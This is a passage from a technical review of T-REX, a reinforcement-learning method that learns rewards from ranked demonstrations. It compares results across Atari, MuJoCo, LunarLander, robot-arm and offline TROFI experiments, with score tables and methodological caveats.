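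A simpler test, which doesn't need the bell-curve assumption, is to count the runs that beat the best demonstration. If each run had an even chance of doing so, all three would succeed one time in eight, so three wins out of three are only modest evidence. Five out of five would happen by chance about 3 per cent of the time.

The same spreads can be used to roughly correct the T-REX scores, since the best of three runs is expected to exceed the mean by about 0.85 standard deviations. If T-REX varied as much as D-REX did here, its mean scores would have been about 1,900 in Beam Rider, 88 in Breakout, 25,000 in Q\*bert, 725 in Seaquest and 870 in Space Invaders. All five would still beat the best demonstration given to T-REX. In Pong, the mean would have been about −14, below the best demonstration's −6. The D-REX runs used different demonstrations, so these estimates show only that reporting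 the best seed probably didn't account for most of T-REX's wins over the best demonstration.

### Single frames instead of snippets

In a 2021 student project at Georgia Tech, *Outperforming Suboptimal Demonstrations with T-REX and AIRL*, Arora, Del Matto and Vaska tested a simplified T-REX that trains the reward network on pairs of single states and actions instead of 50-step snippets. This gives many more comparisons but noisier labels, because one moment contains little information about the quality of a whole trajectory.

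They trained PPO on the true reward and chose five policies, from random to fully trained. They recorded 250 trajectories from each. The reward network then learned from all the policies up to a given quality level:

| Best policy included | HalfCheetah, best demonstrator | HalfCheetah, T-REX | Pendulum, best demonstrator | Pendulum, T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 250 | 35 | −1,250 | −1,280 |
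| 50% | 750 | 2,409 | −900 | −1,463 |
| 75% | 1,500 | 2,360 | −550 | −1,452 |
| 100% | 2,250 | 2,248 | −200 | −1,290 |

On HalfCheetah, T-REX beat the best demonstrator at the two intermediate levels. At the 50 per cent level, it scored more than three times as much as that demonstrator and slightly more than the fully trained policy. It failed at the lowest level, where the data came only from a random policy and a poor one. Every comparison there favoured whatever distinguished the poor policy from random movement, which may differ from what makes a good runner.

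On Pendulum, which requires balancing an arm on a pivot, T-REX fell short at every level, even though the reward network gave better policies higher average rewards on all the tasks tested. Arora and colleagues suggested that good and bad policies pass through many of the same states in such a simple task, so a single state and action can't distinguish them. They thought longer snippets might solve the problem but didn't test this on Pendulum.

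T-REX also got the maximum score on a third task, Inverted Pendulum, at every level. This is weak evidence that the ranking helps, because adversarial IRL sometimes reached the maximum too, even when it learned from random behaviour.

The students also added the trained policy's trajectories to the original demonstrations, ranked everything again and trained a new reward. When they used the learned reward for the new ranking, five rounds of this raised the HalfCheetah score at the 50 per cent level from 2,409 to 2,513. At the lowest level the score was still only 28, so repeating the process didn't correct a reward that was wrong at the start.

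All these scores are maximum values, and Arora and colleagues restarted many runs that did badly early on. The HalfCheetah wins therefore show what their version could achieve, but not how often it would succeed. The team also had only one graphics processor and little time for tuning, so poor settings may partly explain the failures.

### Opposite results on LunarLander

T-REX has both clearly succeeded and clearly failed on LunarLander, in which a policy must land a small spacecraft. The DI-engine developers recorded demonstrations from nine PPO policies saved during training, the best scoring about −50. Their T-REX policy reached about 200 within two million steps. They did not report the number of seeds.

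In *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025) got −171 with T-REX on the same task, also after two million PPO steps, from much better demonstrations. They ran T-REX as a baseline for a rival method on five tasks, with 100 demonstrations per task and three seeds. They also tested a version whose reward was a weighted sum of hand-made features, such as speed and body angle.

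| Task | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | T-REX | T-REX with hand-made features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 76 | 194 | 199 | 199 |
| LunarLander | 112 | 284 | −171 | 195 |
| Hopper | 939 | 3,441 | 1,335 | 2,657 |
| HalfCheetah | 680 | 1,483 | 1,017 | 1,535 |
| Walker2d | 968 | 4,293 | 20 | 90 |
| LunarLander, human players | 173 | 303 | −569 | −310 |

With computer-generated demonstrations, ordinary T-REX beat the average demonstration on three of five tasks, but it beat the best demonstration only on CartPole. This was a harder test than the original MuJoCo experiments, where Brown and colleagues had deliberately left out the better trajectories. Here, the best Hopper demonstration scored almost four times the average.

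The ranking was also coarser, because Shah and colleagues sorted the demonstrations into four quality levels. If the levels were equal in size, 1,200 of the 4,950 possible pairs would have had no preferred trajectory. This may have made it harder for the network to learn the difference between good and excellent demonstrations.

The hand-made features raised the LunarLander score by 366 points with the same demonstrations and PPO settings, so the original reward network was a large part of the problem there. But the features also make the task easier, because someone has already decided what matters. On HalfCheetah, they included forward speed and the penalty for large torques, which are the two terms of the true reward.

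On Walker2d, T-REX scored 20, close to the worst demonstration's 18. The arbitrary level of the learned reward may have caused this by favouring an early fall, but Shah and colleagues didn't report testing this. On HalfCheetah, where that level makes no difference, T-REX beat the average demonstration, and it also did very well when the researchers removed the best demonstrations.

T-REX could score well with behaviour that the demonstrators might not have accepted. On CartPole, it kept the pole up almost perfectly but moved the cart from side to side much more than the demonstrators had. Shah and colleagues counted a trajectory as acceptable if it was at least as good as a demonstration on every hand-made feature. T-REX almost never met this standard, even on tasks where it scored well. The standard favours their own method, which trains for it directly, but the CartPole example shows that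 a policy can do well on a single reward while neglecting things the demonstrators took care over.

T-REX did especially badly with demonstrations by human players, scoring −569 when the players averaged 173. Every other existing method in the comparison also scored below zero. As with the computer-generated demonstrations, Shah and colleagues did little tuning, so their results are a fair indication of how T-REX might perform without much adjustment, but not of the best it could do.

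### Robot arms and automatic rankings

*Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?* (2022) tested T-REX on five simulated manipulation tasks, ranking the trajectories by an automatic similarity score instead of human judgements or the true reward. The learned returns tracked the true returns well in four of the five tasks, but the final policies beat behavioural cloning in only two.

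T-REX's two wins over behavioural cloning are a respectable result, because behavioural cloning had the demonstrators' actions and T-REX did not. However, T-REX learned four accurate rewards and won only twice. As in the Pendulum test, a reward that orders recorded trajectories correctly may not be enough to train a good policy.

### T-REX rewards without new practice

TROFI learns a reward as T-REX does, but replaces the subsequent practice in the environment with training on a fixed set of recordings. Sestini and colleagues labelled the recordings with the learned reward, then used TD3+BC to train a policy from them alone. This method trains the policy to choose actions with a high predicted return while penalising actions that differ from the recorded ones.

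The TROFI experiments used five seeds on each of twelve standard datasets, covering Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d at four levels of data quality. Scores are scaled so that random behaviour gets about 0 and an expert gets about 100 on each dataset. In the main results, TROFI's scores on the twelve datasets add up to 1,017.5, compared with 992.0 for the same training method with the true reward.

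That advantage depends on choosing the best setting afterwards. Sestini and colleagues tested TROFI with rankings of 100, 50, 10 and 5 per cent of the trajectories, and the main results use whichever scored highest on each dataset. With one setting throughout, TROFI doesn't beat the true reward:

| Reward used for training | Total over twelve datasets |
|---|---|
| True reward | 992.0 |
| TROFI, all trajectories ranked | 959.9 |
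| TROFI, 50% ranked | 987.3 |
| TROFI, 10% ranked | 971.2 |
| TROFI, 5% ranked | 963.4 |
| TROFI, best setting for each dataset | 1,017.5 |
| Constant reward | 436.4 |
| Random reward | 300.2 |

With a fixed setting, the totals are still at least 97 per cent of the true-reward total. Ranking 5 per cent of the trajectories worked about as well as ranking all of them, and Sestini and colleagues could not explain why.

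The learned reward beat the true one on some datasets without any such selection. On Hopper's medium-quality data, TROFI scored 80.3 with every trajectory ranked, compared with 59.3 for the true reward. Sestini and colleagues suggested that the learned reward was easier for TD3+BC to use. TD3+BC has to predict each action's future reward, and on this dataset its predictions were more accurate for the learned reward.

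TROFI also includes a constant-reward comparison, which is missing from the original T-REX experiments. The learned reward's total score was more than double the constant reward's, so it must have contained information about good movement. A thirteenth dataset, from a 3D city game, was much less informative because a constant reward scored almost as well as TROFI (33.1 versus 34.5).

TROFI is an easier test of the reward than the original experiments because its penalty for departing from recorded actions gives the policy a strong incentive to stay near recorded behaviour. Nine of the twelve datasets also contain expert behaviour alone, a mix of expert and weaker behaviour, or a policy's whole training history up to a medium level. TROFI's results therefore support T-REX as a way to tell good recorded behaviour from bad, but they are much weaker evidence that it can extrapolate to behaviour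 better than any in the data.
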